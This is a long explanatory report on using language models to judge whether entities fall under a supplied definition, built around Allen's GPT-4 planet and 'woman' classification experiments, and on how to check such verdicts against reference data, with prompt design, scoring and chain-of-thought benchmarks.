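# Using language models to judge whether something falls under a concept, and checking their verdicts against reference data

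## What it means to ask a model whether something falls under a concept

A large language model is a computer program, trained on a very large body of text, that continues whatever text it receives. One use is classification, in which a user supplies the definition of a category and a description of a thing, and the model outputs a verdict on whether the thing belongs to the category.

In August 2006 the International Astronomical Union (IAU) defined a planet as a celestial body that orbits the Sun, has enough mass for its own gravity to pull it into a nearly round shape, and has "cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit". Wikipedia describes 2MASS J03552337+1133437 as a brown dwarf (an object heavier than most planets but too light to burn as a star does) in the constellation Taurus, about 29.8 light-years from Earth. Is it a planet by the IAU's definition?

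Allen (2023), in *Conceptual engineering using large language models*, put this question to OpenAI's GPT-4. The model wrote a short argument and then answered "negative", on the grounds that the description calls the body a brown dwarf and doesn't place it in orbit around the Sun. The second ground is enough by itself, since a body nearly thirty light-years away does not orbit the Sun. The first is weaker, because the IAU's definition does not include brown dwarfs, so the model must have drawn on something else. Wikidata, a public database built by volunteers and automated processes, lists the same body as a planet, but Allen agreed with GPT-4's answer.

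### The parts of the method

The *concept* is the category, here "planet". The *definition* is the text that states the conditions for falling under it. Philosophers call such a definition intensional because it gives a condition instead of listing the members. The *extension* is the set of all things that fall under the concept; for the IAU's "planet", it has eight members, from Mercury to Neptune. The *entity* is the thing being judged, and the model receives only its name and a description. The *rationale* is the argument the model writes, and the *verdict* is its final "positive" or "negative".

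The classification is *zero-shot* because GPT-4 received no examples of bodies labeled as planets or non-planets and had no training specific to this task. A prompt is the text that the user sends, and *chain-of-thought* prompting means having the model write out reasoning before it answers.

"Zero-shot" describes the prompt and the lack of special training, not what was in the model's earlier training data. A model may already have been trained on thousands of pages about brown dwarfs, and perhaps on Wikidata's own entries. Allen and Groth (2024) applied the method to many more concepts in *Evaluating Class Membership Relations in Knowledge Graphs using Large Language Models*. They list as a limitation that they did not account for the possibility that the models had processed the test data in training.

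Wikidata is a *knowledge graph*, a database of statements that each consist of a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Jupiter, instance of, planet". To find the extension of a class in such a graph, Allen and Groth take every entity recorded as a direct instance of the class, then add the instances of its subclasses, of their subclasses, and so on. The resulting extension can differ from the one that the definition fixes, as the brown dwarf shows.

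Checking verdicts requires a *reference set* of entities whose membership labels come from people or a curated source. Comparing each verdict with its label gives four possible outcomes.

| | Verdict "positive" | Verdict "negative" |
|---|---|---|
| Label: member | true positive | false negative |
| Label: non-member | false positive | true negative |

Jupiter with a positive verdict is a true positive. Pluto, which the IAU's press release of 2006 classes as a dwarf planet, would be a false positive if the model called it a planet and a true negative if the model turned it away. The brown dwarf is a false negative when Wikidata supplies the labels. "False" here means only "contrary to the label", and in this instance the label is probably the thing at fault. (Readers who go to the original papers should know that the pseudo-code in both of them swaps the names of the two kinds of error, and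 that one of Allen's captions calls the brown dwarf a false positive.)

*Sensitivity* is the share of true members that receive a positive verdict. *Specificity* is the share of true non-members that receive a negative verdict. In practice, both are calculated by treating the labels as correct, so errors in the labels carry over into the scores.

### Carnap's robot

The idea of questioning a machine about its concepts is much older than language models. In *Meaning and Synonymy in Natural Languages*, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap (1955) wanted to show that a word's meaning can be studied empirically, just as its extension, the range of things it applies to, can. He imagines a linguist who learns German by questioning one speaker, Karl. The linguist presents things and asks whether Karl would call each of them a "Hund". Karl says yes to some, no to others, and won't say either way about a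 few. The size of that undecided group indicates how vague the word is for him. From his answers, the linguist determines the word's extension, at least among the things available to show him.

The extension does not determine the *intension*, which Carnap describes as the general condition a thing must meet before the speaker will apply the word. Suppose one linguist translates "Pferd" as "horse" and another translates it as "horse or unicorn". Since there are no unicorns, the two translations have the same extension, and Karl's answers about actual animals cannot decide between them. Carnap proposes asking about possible cases as well. The linguist describes a horse-like animal with one horn in the middle of its forehead and asks whether Karl would call it a "Pferd".

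Late in the paper, Carnap replaces Karl with a robot. It has one input for an object to look at, another for a description, and a third for a predicate, such as the word "planet". It can affirm, deny or abstain, and it abstains when, for instance, the description gives too little information to decide. The investigator can find out what the robot means by the word either by trying cases and recording the responses or by calculating from the robot's blueprint how it would respond to any input. Carnap thought calculation was the more powerful method because it could give a general answer. No one can yet do that calculation for a large language model, so investigators have to try cases.

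Allen presents the method as a realisation of Carnap's experiment and describes the robot as receiving a definition together with a description. A later abstract, *Carnap's Robot Redux*, repeats that account. This is a loose reading of Carnap, because his robot receives the word without a definition, and the investigator hopes to recover the word's meaning from the answers, whereas Allen's version supplies the meaning with the question.

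Carnap's robot can be mistaken about an object, but it has no outside definition to misapply, because its pattern of answers is the evidence for what it means by "planet". A model that receives the IAU's definition can misapply it, or ignore it and answer from the associations it learned for the word in training. Allen also removed the option to abstain. The model must answer "positive" or "negative" and is instructed to choose "negative" when the information is insufficient, so a negative verdict may mean "no" or "cannot tell".

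### Classification procedures

The other source is a recent debate about *conceptual engineering*, which Chalmers, in *What is Conceptual Engineering and What Should It Be?*, defines as the design, implementation and evaluation of concepts. Koch, Löhr and Pinder (2023), in *Recent work in the theory of conceptual engineering*, give the example of a philosopher who says that state-sponsored cyberattacks on central military or civilian targets are always acts of war. This can be read as a claim about the concept of war that people already have, or about war itself. A conceptual engineer reads it as a proposal about which concept people ought to have, even if that concept differs from the present one. The IAU's vote on "planet" is a common example of conceptual engineering. Another is the philosopher Sally Haslanger's definition of "woman" in terms of social subordination, which Allen also tested.

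Philosophers disagree about what a conceptual engineer designs. Herman Cappelen, whose 2018 book set the terms of the debate, holds that conceptual engineers target the intensions of words, and doubts that anyone has much control over them. Jennifer Nado replies with a thought experiment, reported by Koch and colleagues, in which a god of semantics reveals that "marriage" refers, and always will refer, only to a partnership between a man and a woman. Nado thinks reformers would still try to persuade people to classify same-sex couples with other married couples, because they want to change how people classify things.

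Nado therefore proposes that conceptual engineers design *classification procedures*, which are "recipes" for determining whether a given entity is in or out of a category. A classification procedure is abstract, and several people can follow the same one with varying success. Koch and colleagues discuss this proposal alongside rival accounts, on which the targets are speakers' intended meanings, psychological concepts or social norms, and they don't choose between them. Allen's method can be used whichever account is right. Someone who thinks that conceptual engineers really change social norms can still learn something from seeing how a hundred cases are classified under a proposed definition.

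Nado also distinguishes well-defined procedures, which fix a set of members for every possible world, from procedures that leave gaps or produce contradictions. Nado accepts that some of these less complete procedures are reasonable tools. Allen places the prompted classifiers in the second group because they take no description of a possible world as input. Adding one would turn a definition into a function from worlds to sets of entities, and *Carnap's Robot Redux* sketches that construction. It works in theory, but only testing can show whether a model's answers are stable enough to amount to a function.

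### From recipe to prompt

To a computer scientist, Nado's procedure looks like a binary classifier, which sorts inputs into two classes. Allen built one from an ordinary-language definition and a language model, using a prompting technique from *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022). Earlier chain-of-thought work had put worked examples in the prompt. Kojima and colleagues replaced the examples with the sentence "Let's think step by step". They then sent a second prompt, containing the question and the model's reasoning, to extract a final answer.

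Reasoning before answering raised one OpenAI model's accuracy on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, from 17.7 to 78.7 per cent. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a test of commonsense questions, fell from 68.8 to 64.6 per cent. The models are long out of date, and the figures are weak evidence about current ones. Still, the original case for reasoning first rested largely on arithmetic and symbolic puzzles, and judging whether something is a planet has at least as much in common with answering commonsense questions as with solving those puzzles.

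Allen's classifier keeps the two steps. With *M* for the model's output under the relevant prompt:

rationale = *M*(concept, definition, entity, description)

verdict = *M*(concept, definition, entity, description, rationale)

The rationale is thus part of the input from which the model produces the verdict.

Two older ways to build a classifier are to train it on labelled examples and to write a formal rule. A trained classifier of planets would learn from bodies that people had already sorted, and would not need the text of the IAU's definition. If astronomers changed the definition, someone would have to relabel the examples and train the classifier again. To use a formal rule, someone would translate the definition into a database query that returns every body that orbits the Sun, is nearly round, and has cleared its orbit. The query's results are guaranteed to follow from the rule. But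 the translation takes work, and the database must record whether each body satisfies each clause, which is hard to do for "cleared its orbit".

A prompted model takes the definition as the experts wrote it, and a description in plain prose. Allen and Groth say they use this approach because it lets knowledge engineers use what experts have written without first converting it into symbols. Adding a new definition only requires writing a new paragraph in the prompt. However, unlike with a formal rule, the output isn't guaranteed to follow from the definition.

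### Following the definition and matching the labels

Because that guarantee is missing, whether a verdict follows from the supplied definition and description is a separate question from whether it matches the label in the reference set.

The verdict on the brown dwarf follows from the IAU's definition and contradicts Wikidata's label. A positive verdict on a planet of another star would match Wikidata's label but contradict the IAU's definition, which, taken literally, covers only bodies that orbit the Sun. Allen tested the IAU's wording on fifty Wikidata planets and fifty non-planets, and GPT-4 agreed with Wikidata on 98 of the hundred. Only eight bodies meet the definition as worded, so at least 41 of the positive verdicts contradicted it. GPT-4 may have read "the Sun" loosely as "its star", or it may have made little use of the definition, and the agreement score can't distinguish between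 these explanations.

For conceptual engineers, the two questions should have different answers in some cases, because a revised definition is meant to move some things into or out of the category. If people assigned the reference labels under the old concept, a model that applies the new definition correctly will be marked wrong in those cases. For example, a list of planets from before 2006 would include Pluto, so a model that followed the IAU's definition would be marked wrong for leaving it out.

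To test whether the model follows the supplied definition of "planet" or its own prior notion, we need entities on which the two give different answers. Adding entities on which they give the same answer does not help, however many there are. Carnap's two linguists had a similar problem, because they could agree on every actual animal and still disagree about what "Pferd" means.

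## Writing the prompts and reading off the verdict

Allen's classifier builds each of its two prompts from a *template*, a fixed text with named slots. The first template has slots for the concept's name and definition and for the entity's name and description. The second adds a slot for the rationale.

Allen calls a set of slot-fillings a *substitution*, written θ, and writes the filled-in template as instantiate(*P*, θ). For a concept *c* and an entity *e*, the procedure is:

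θ₀ = {concept: name of *c*; definition: text defining *c*; entity: name of *e*; description: text describing *e*}

*R* = arg max over *T* of *p*(*T* | instantiate(*P*₁, θ₀))

θ₁ = θ₀ ∪ {rationale: *R*}

*V* = arg max over *T* of *p*(*T* | instantiate(*P*₂, θ₁))

classify(*c*, *e*) = (*R*, *V*)

*R* is the rationale and *V* is the verdict, and *P*₁ and *P*₂ are their templates, respectively. The expression *p*(*T* | …) is the probability that the model assigns to the text *T* as a continuation of the prompt, and "arg max" picks the most probable text.

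The verdict depends on the exact text in every slot, on the two templates and on the model, although the notation makes it look like a function of only a concept and an entity. Two people who ask about the same body but take their descriptions from different encyclopedias can get different verdicts, even though *c* and *e* are the same.

### The brown dwarf in both calls

For 2MASS J03552337+1133437, the brown dwarf that Wikidata lists as a planet, the slots held the following.

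| Slot | Content | Used in |
|---|---|---|
| concept | planet | both calls |
| definition | the IAU's final text of 24 August 2006: orbits the Sun, is nearly round, has cleared its orbit | both calls |
| entity | 2MASS J03552337+1133437 | both calls |
| description | Wikipedia's summary: a brown dwarf of spectral type L5γ in Taurus, about 29.8 light-years away | both calls |
| rationale | the paragraph GPT-4 wrote in the first call | second call |

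Below the slots, the first template has an instruction to "provide an argument for the assertion that {entity} is a(n) {concept}". GPT-4 did not write one. It began by stating that the definition "cannot support the assertion", then gave the two grounds already described. It reasonably left out roundness and the clearing of the orbit, since failing one condition is enough to rule the entity out.

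The second prompt repeated the four slots, added this paragraph, and asked whether the body is a planet. GPT-4 answered "negative".

GPT-4 wrote that there is "no information provided" that the body orbits the Sun, although the distance in the description rules this out. The second template makes "negative" the answer when information is insufficient, so a "negative" verdict can mean either "no" or "cannot tell", and only the rationale hints at which.

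Allen tried two other definitions of "planet", one from the Oxford English Dictionary and one from a draft the IAU considered eight days before the final text. The draft requires an orbit around "a star", so the objection about the Sun no longer applies. GPT-4 still answered "negative" under both, and Allen reports that it did so because the body is a brown dwarf. None of the three definitions mentions brown dwarfs, so GPT-4 seems to have based its answer mostly on that phrase in the description and on what it had learned in training.

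### How the wording can move verdicts

The first template contains an instruction to argue for membership but none to argue against it, although Allen describes the rationale as arguing "for or against". The second prompt includes the rationale and an instruction to use its argument, so a one-sided rationale can push the verdict towards "positive". This may have happened when GPT-4 judged whether a novelist was a woman, using a definition from the Homosaurus, a vocabulary of LGBTQ+ terms. The definition covers adults who self-identify as women, and the only relevant facts in the description were that the novelist is queer and uses she/they pronouns. GPT-4 wrote that the novelist "may identify as a woman", concluded that one could argue for membership, and answered "positive". Allen agreed with the verdict and thought that Wikidata was wrong. But "may" means that GPT-4's rationale fell short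 of being sure, so the answer should have been "negative" under the second template's rule.

The first template also restricts the model to "only the information in the above definition". Allen wanted to keep the model's background knowledge out of its reading of the definition. Taken literally, though, the phrase also excludes the description, which contains the facts the model needs to argue that a body is a planet. A total ban on background knowledge would not work either, because the model needs some astronomy to infer "does not orbit the Sun" from "29.8 light-years". A clearer instruction would tell the model to take the conditions for membership from the definition and the facts about the entity from the description, and to use general knowledge only to connect the two.

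The rule about insufficient information instead favours "negative". Allen's example is Waltraud Klasnic, a former governor of the Austrian state of Styria, judged by Haslanger's definition of "woman". That definition requires that people observe or imagine certain bodily features in a person, and that these features contribute to the person's subordination. GPT-4 answered "negative" because it found too little information on either point. Allen counts this as the model's error, partly because GPT-4 misread one clause and overlooked cues such as the feminine form of the governor's title. But encyclopedia summaries almost never report whether someone's bodily features contribute to their subordination. If GPT-4 had applied the rule strictly, it would have rejected nearly all fifty women in the sample, but it accepted 48 of them, so it applied the rule inconsistently.

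The upward and downward pushes act on different entities, so nothing in the design makes them balance out. The one-sided request matters most when the model can build a plausible case for a non-member, and the default to "negative" matters most when a true member's description contains little information. Suppose a sample has 100 members and 100 non-members, and each push produces ten errors. The classifier still returns the correct total of 100 positive verdicts, but twenty of its 200 verdicts are wrong. With shorter descriptions or a vaguer concept, the total would be wrong too.

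Of these choices, Allen lists the restriction to the definition and the forced choice between two answers as untested, but not the one-sided request. Allen and Groth say they wrote their templates by hand and refined them between June and October 2023, but they don't report which entities they tried them on. Anyone who develops templates this way should settle the wording before running it on the reference set. Otherwise, the score partly measures how well they adapted the wording to those entities.

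### Where the description comes from

For Wikidata, Allen and Groth used the summary from each entity's Wikipedia page as its description. For CaLiGraph, a knowledge graph that software extracts from Wikipedia and a related database, they retrieved up to twenty database entries for each entity and had GPT-4 turn them into prose. They obtained the class definitions the same way, so each definition is an encyclopedia summary or a generated paragraph, not a text that experts had agreed on.

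Some Wikidata descriptions contained only the entity's name, and the entries retrieved for CaLiGraph sometimes omitted the relevant facts. One of the two researchers reviewed the cases where the best model's verdicts differed from the graphs, and attributed 34 of 136 disagreements on Wikidata and 28 of 77 on CaLiGraph to missing data. A user can find the worst of these gaps before calling the model by listing descriptions that are very short or only repeat the name.

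A description can also contain the answer. Allen and Groth's set of database statements about an entity includes the one that assigns the entity to its class. If that statement is retrieved, it may end up in the generated description, and the model can match the graph's label by copying it. They do not mention removing such statements. The best model matched CaLiGraph's labels 90 per cent of the time and Wikidata's 83 per cent. Leaked answers could explain some of that difference, though CaLiGraph is also more uniform than Wikidata.

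Wikipedia summaries have a milder form of the same problem, because they usually open with what kind of thing the entity is. A test of whether a model can apply a definition is best run without any statement that names the class or one of its subclasses. But someone who only wants the right answer about a new entity has no reason to hide useful facts from the model.

### One call or two, and how to put the question

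The two steps also fit in a single prompt. In *Refining Wikidata Taxonomy using Large Language Models*, Peng, Bonald and Alam (2024) gave an open model the names and descriptions of two Wikidata classes and asked how they were related. The model had to write an explanation and then choose "subclass of", "superclass of", "equivalent to", "irrelevant to" or "None". The order matters because a language model writes from left to right, so an explanation written after the answer cannot have influenced it.

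A single call uses fewer input tokens because the program sends the definition and description only once. With two calls, a researcher can edit or replace the rationale and see whether the verdict changes. A one-word reply is also easier to get from a prompt that requests nothing else. Neither arrangement guarantees that the rationale and verdict agree. Peng and colleagues found occasional mismatches within a single reply. In one, the explanation described an input device as a kind of physical interface, but the answer reversed the relation. Allen used two calls and found that GPT-4 sometimes gave a verdict its own rationale did not support.

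The question from Peng and colleagues is neutral because it asks which relation holds and its wording favours none of the options. A neutral version of Allen's first instruction would ask the model to argue whether or not the entity falls under the concept. *FramingQA* (2026), a benchmark covering law, medicine, finance and robotics, tests leading questions, which name either the correct answer or a wrong one. It attributes the resulting errors to the model reasoning from a false presupposition in the question. Allen's instruction is less loaded. It presupposes only that there is some argument for membership, and GPT-4 was able to reject even that for the brown dwarf.

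Even seemingly harmless changes to a prompt can change the verdict. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) compares two prompts for choosing the better of two answers, one beginning "You are an impartial judge" and the other asking for a fair and unbiased evaluator. With ten questions, two models and twenty trials each, switching prompts changed which answer won most trials in 5 of 20 cases. The sample is small, and the prompts were not quite equivalent, because one also had step-by-step instructions. The paper's conclusion that the judge is the model together with its prompt is still sound. A score obtained with one template therefore does not automatically carry over to another.

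To find out how much the wording matters, a user has to allow for the verdicts that would have changed anyway. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, do this by sending each original prompt twice. Their *consistency rate*, CR, is the share of verdicts that stay the same on repetition. Their *robustness rate*, RR, is the share that stay the same when the prompt changes in a way that should make no difference. The effect of the change is the excess:

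*E* = (1 − RR) − (1 − CR) = CR − RR

Suppose 96 per cent of verdicts stay the same when the prompt is repeated, and 88 per cent stay the same when its wording is changed from one-sided to neutral. The wording then accounts for about 8 of the 12 percentage points of change. This figure does not show the direction of the changes, so it also helps to count how many verdicts went from "negative" to "positive" and how many went the other way.

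### A "cannot tell" answer

Allen suggests allowing a third value, "undefined", instead of the forced choice. This would separate Klasnic's case, in which GPT-4 reported that it had too little information, from cases in which the description shows that the entity fails the definition. It would not separate missing facts from vagueness, since a model might answer "cannot tell" either because the description omits something or because the definition does not settle the case however much one knows. If the difference matters, the prompt needs a separate label for each.

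Allen mentions weak Kleene logic for this purpose, but it needs some care. In weak Kleene logic, a compound statement is undefined whenever any part is undefined. Suppose someone checks the IAU's definition clause by clause. The brown dwarf does not orbit the Sun, and the description leaves out whether it has cleared its orbit. Weak Kleene logic makes "is a planet" undefined, even though one clause has failed. In *strong* Kleene logic, one false part makes the whole conjunction false, which is the result an astronomer would want.

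Another way to get a third result is to ask two questions. In *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (2025), a model judges separately whether it can verify a claim and whether it can refute it. If it can do neither, the result marks a gap in the model's knowledge. The paper's example is a claim about who discovered America.

When a prompt allows a third answer, models may use it on cases they could have decided. *Text Classification via Large Language Models* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2023) shows three prompts for labelling text from film reviews as positive or negative, each with the input "press the delete key". A plain prompt produced "Neutral", which was not one of the options. With "Let's think step by step", the model wrote that it was not possible to classify the text. A third prompt, which had the model list clues, reason from them and then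 choose, produced "Negative", with the explanation that deleting means removing something. The forced answer was probably right, since the phrase is almost certainly an insult in a film review, but the same prompt would also have forced an answer for a text with no sentiment.

### Temperature and unusable replies

The "arg max" in Allen's formula is an idealisation. A model produces text one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and a setting called *temperature* controls how often it picks a token other than the most probable one. Even at temperature zero, when it always picks the most probable token, the finished text may not be the most probable one, because a text that starts with a slightly less probable token can be much more probable as a whole.

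Allen and Groth used a temperature of 0.1, and Peng and colleagues used zero to get repeatable results. A low temperature makes sense if the aim is one verdict per entity, but it does not make the verdict more likely to be correct. A model that is wrong about an entity at temperature zero will tend to be wrong in the same way every time. Higher temperatures can be useful for drawing several rationales and seeing how often the verdict changes, which Allen and Groth leave for future work.

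A program then has to turn the reply into a verdict. Allen's second template has the model answer with only one of the two words, in lower case. The safest check is to remove stray spaces and punctuation and then require an exact match, because a program that searches for "positive" anywhere in the reply will accept "not positive". Models also give answers that aren't on the list of options. When Peng and colleagues asked how "coke plant" and "coke" were related, the model made coke a subclass of "coke plant's product", a class it had invented.

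Many providers now offer *structured output*, which restricts the reply to a format the user specifies, such as a field that can hold only "positive", "negative" or "cannot tell". This prevents answers like "Neutral". It also forces the model to choose an option even when none fits, which is a good reason to include "cannot tell". Any field for the rationale should come before the field for the verdict.

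For replies that are still unusable, there are several possible policies:

- Send the request again, and record how often this was necessary.
- Count the reply as "negative", which adds to the downward push already in the template.
- Leave the entity out and report the number left out. Lukassen and colleagues do this when a model refuses, fails or gives no verdict, which was rare in their tests.
- Count the reply as an error. Allen's pseudo-code does this, perhaps by accident: for a member, anything other than "positive" is an error, and for a non-member, anything other than "negative" is.

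Counting unusable replies as errors is a fair way to score a classifier, but it works only where there are labels. Leaving unusable replies out can inflate the model's score if it tends to give them on the hard cases.

Another option, available since September 2026, is a model that returns numbers instead of text, so there is no text to parse. Simon Willison describes one from the company TypeSafe AI in *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM* (2026). For a yes/no question, it returns a value between 0 and 1 for its confidence that the statement is true. OpenAI made a similar service generally available in October (*Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API*, 2026). The user has to choose a cut-off and gets no rationale to read. Lukassen and colleagues tested eight such models at choosing the better of two answers. The models were 37 times cheaper than current language models and more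 consistent, but irrelevant features of the prompt affected their verdicts more. All eight changed some verdicts when the two answers swapped places.

### Models that reason before they answer

GPT-4, as Allen used it in 2023, reasoned only in the text it wrote in reply. Current models produce a stretch of reasoning first, often out of the user's sight, and then the reply. Used with such a model, the two calls become:

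first call: θ₀ → hidden reasoning → rationale

second call: θ₁ → hidden reasoning → verdict

The rationale is now only one of the texts that lead to the verdict. In the first call, the model may conclude that the entity is not a member but still argue for membership, as instructed. In the second, it may reason about the question again and reject the rationale. This could weaken the effect of the one-sided request, but the prompt still includes the instruction to use the rationale's argument, and we cannot tell from Allen's experiments which matters more. For most purposes, a single neutral call is enough. A user who wants a record can ask for a short rationale with the verdict, and should save the reasoning separately if the provider makes it available.

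OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two models built for this kind of use. The user supplies a written policy and a piece of content, and the model returns its reasoning and a conclusion about how the policy applies. The policy serves as the definition and the content as the description. One of OpenAI's examples is a video game forum that wants to identify posts about cheating. The forum's moderators could rewrite their policy and apply the new version the same day, without retraining the model. The models apply the forum's policy zero-shot, but OpenAI trained them for the general task of applying policies.

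OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) includes a test in which a model receives several policies at once and scores a point only if it is right about all of them. gpt-oss-safeguard-120b scored 46.3 per cent, compared with 43.2 for gpt-5-thinking, a much larger general model, and 32.5 for the model OpenAI built it from. This strict scoring understates how often the models are right about a single policy. With ten policies and independent errors, for example, a model that was right 93 per cent of the time on each would get all ten right only 48 per cent of the time. OpenAI also notes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still do better.

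Moderation models that take a written policy also differ in whether they give a rationale or a bare answer. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) describes a small model that accepts a policy in free text and, when its reasoning is switched on, writes a short argument applying the policy before it gives the verdict. Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak (2026), in *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models*, introduce an even smaller model that takes the user's policy, returns only scores between 0 and 1, and is fast enough for live chat.

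The output of models that write text still has to be parsed. Mozilla.ai's documentation for its *gpt-oss-safeguard* component describes adding an instruction to the user's policy so that the reply ends in "VIOLATION" or "SAFE". The reasoning before that word also needs checking, because OpenAI warns that it can contain invented material, including language that does not match the policy the model was supposed to apply.

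## What the rationale adds and how far it can be trusted

In Allen's method, the model writes a rationale before every verdict. This takes time and money, and is worthwhile only if the rationale makes the verdicts more accurate or shows a reader why the model gave them. Writing a rationale might make the verdicts more accurate even if it omits what influenced them, or it might fully explain them without making them more accurate.

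### Accuracy and cost

The early evidence that reasoning before answering helps came largely from arithmetic and puzzles. *TextReasoningBench* (Guo, Zhang and Qin, 2026) tested it on classification, using nine language models (ten according to the abstract) and five sets of short texts. Each combination of model, task and prompting strategy was run five times. Two tasks are fairly objective: sorting news items into four topics, and sorting questions by the type of answer they call for, such as a person or a location. The other three are subjective: judging whether a film review is positive, whether a tweet is ironic, and whether a tweet is sarcastic.

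They compared seven strategies:

- *Direct answer*: the model gives only the label.
- *Chain-of-thought*: the prompt adds "Let's think step by step".
- *Majority voting*, also called self-consistency: the model writes several independent chains, and the most common label wins.
- *Tree of thoughts*: the model branches out from partial chains and follows the most promising branches.
- *Graph of thoughts*: the model can also merge branches and return to earlier ones.
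- *Bagging of cues*: the model writes several short, separate pieces of evidence, each with a tentative label, and the labels are combined.
- *Long chain-of-thought*: the model may write up to 2,048 tokens instead of 512.

The main score is macro-F1. For a single label, F1 is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and precision. Precision is the share of the model's uses of that label that are correct. Macro-F1 averages F1 over the labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one.

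Guo and colleagues describe the gains from chain-of-thought and voting on the five large models as typically 1 to 3 per cent, but their results vary more than that. The table shows the change in macro-F1 points relative to a direct answer, averaged over the five tasks.

| Model | Chain-of-thought | Majority voting | Long chain | Tree of thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +3.6 | +2.9 | +5.0 | −6.4 |
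| Kimi-K2 | +0.3 | +0.7 | +4.4 | −4.0 |
| Qwen3-Max | +0.1 | +1.9 | −1.0 | −5.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.2 | +0.4 | +1.7 | +0.7 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | −1.4 | −0.7 | −0.8 | −3.8 |

Plain chain-of-thought raised 15 of the 25 scores, and voting raised 18. Chain-of-thought improved scores by only half a point on average, and all of that gain came from DeepSeek-V3.2. The other four models lost 0.3 points on average. GPT-5.2, which had the best direct answers on four of the five tasks, hardly changed.

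Guo and colleagues also conclude that reasoning helps more on subjective tasks than on objective ones. Their figures support this for long chains, which gained 2.6 points on subjective tasks and 0.7 on objective ones, although Gemini-2.5-Flash and Qwen3-Max scored lower on irony and sarcasm. Plain chain-of-thought on the large models helped more on objective tasks, with an average gain of 0.9 points compared with 0.2 on subjective ones.

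Chain-of-thought changed small models' scores much more, in both directions. It raised Qwen3-8B from 44.0 to 66.1 on irony and lowered Llama-3.1-8B from 62.1 to 52.2 on sarcasm. Some of the large gains probably come from correcting a bias toward one label. Gemma-3-4B's direct answers on sarcasm were right only 28.6 per cent of the time, when random guessing would give 50, and a model scores that low on a two-label task only if it strongly favours the rarer label. Chain-of-thought raised Gemma-3-4B's accuracy to 50.1 per cent.

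Reasoning can help with one item and hurt with a similar one, as examples from Guo and colleagues show. Asked to classify "What is the deepest lake in the US?", a model answering directly chose "entity", and chain-of-thought corrected this to "location". For a question about which US river people call the Big Muddy, the direct answer was "location", which was correct, but voting over chains of thought changed it to "entity". Both labels fit a lake or a river, so the right answer depends on how the dataset's makers distinguished them, and the prompt contained only the labels' names.

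That limits what we can learn from the benchmark about Allen's method, which supplies a definition. With a definition like the IAU's, which has three conditions, the model can check each condition in turn, so reasoning may help more than it does with a bare label. But the model also has more chances to make a mistake. A user can test whether the rationale helps by running the reference set with and without it.

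Other comparisons are also mixed. In *GTA* (2025), switching on the built-in reasoning of a small model, Qwen3-4B, raised its accuracy on all four classification tasks, for example from 80.4 to 90.0 per cent on BBC news topics and from 51.2 to 58.0 per cent on emotions. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (2025) compares prompting with and without chain of thought on clinical notes and patient queries, and reports that chain of thought fails there.

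The number of tokens a method uses is easier to predict than its benefit. For GPT-5.2, a run took about 82,000 tokens with direct answers, 170,000 with chain-of-thought, 299,000 with long chains, 1.06 million with voting and 1.40 million with tree of thoughts. Voting used 13 times as many tokens as direct answers and gained 0.4 points, while long chains used less than four times as many and gained 1.7. Putting even a few labelled items in the prompt may help more than asking for reasoning. Four examples raised Qwen3-8B's score for direct answers on news topics from 78.3 to 86.0, above the 83.9 it reached by reasoning without examples, but on question types they lowered its score from 81.8 to 78.3.

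### What a vote over several rationales measures

A model that writes at a temperature above zero can produce many different rationales for the same entity, and some of them may lead to different verdicts. Let *x* stand for everything in the first prompt, *R* for a rationale and *V* for a verdict. The overall probability of a verdict is then

*p*(*V* | *x*) = Σ over *R* of *p*(*R* | *x*) × *p*(*V* | *x*, *R*)

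A single run samples one rationale, and so only one term of this sum. If the model writes *K* rationales and *k* of them end in "positive", then *k*/*K* estimates *p*(positive | *x*) with a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*K*). With ten rationales and a true probability of 0.7, the standard error is about 0.15, so votes of six to four and eight to two could easily come from the same underlying probability.

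Voting reduces the effect of a stray argument in one rationale, but it doesn't correct a mistake that most of the rationales share. If nearly every rationale for 2MASS J03552337+1133437 rejects it because it is a brown dwarf, the vote will be close to unanimous, even though that reason appears in none of the three definitions Allen tried.

### Confidence and the cut-off

A verdict of "positive" doesn't tell the user how close the decision was. Some providers also return the probabilities of the words the model might have written, and these yield a graded score. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) defines one for a judge that answers yes or no. In this report's terms, if *q*(*v*) is the probability of the word *v* at the point where the verdict comes, the score is

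*p*(positive) = Σ*q*(positive words) / [Σ*q*(positive words) + Σ*q*(negative words)]

The sums are needed because a model can write the same verdict in several ways, for instance with or without a capital letter. Choosing the more probable verdict is the same as using a cut-off of 0.5. A user who needs to avoid false positives can raise the cut-off, but will then miss more true members.

A written rationale makes this adjustment harder. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) had models judge whether texts were unsafe and whether answers went beyond their source material. In one condition the model gave its label at once, and in the other it finished its reasoning first and the researchers then read off the probabilities of the two labels. They measured how many true positives the model still caught when the cut-off was strict enough to keep the false positive rate (one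 minus specificity) below a limit.

On safety, reasoning raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-32B, which had no special training for the task, from 80.5 to 81.8 per cent at the ordinary cut-off. At strict cut-offs, reasoning lowered the model's sensitivity, as the table shows.

| False positive rate allowed | Sensitivity, direct answer | Sensitivity, with reasoning | Sensitivity, average of the two scores |
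|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 36.1% | 24.1% | 33.0% |
| 3% | 54.4% | 44.9% | 52.4% |
| 5% | 62.5% | 57.8% | 61.5% |
| 15% | 78.1% | 78.1% | 78.2% |

For a smaller model that the researchers had trained on safety data, the figure at the 1 per cent limit fell from 40.0 to 13.8 per cent.

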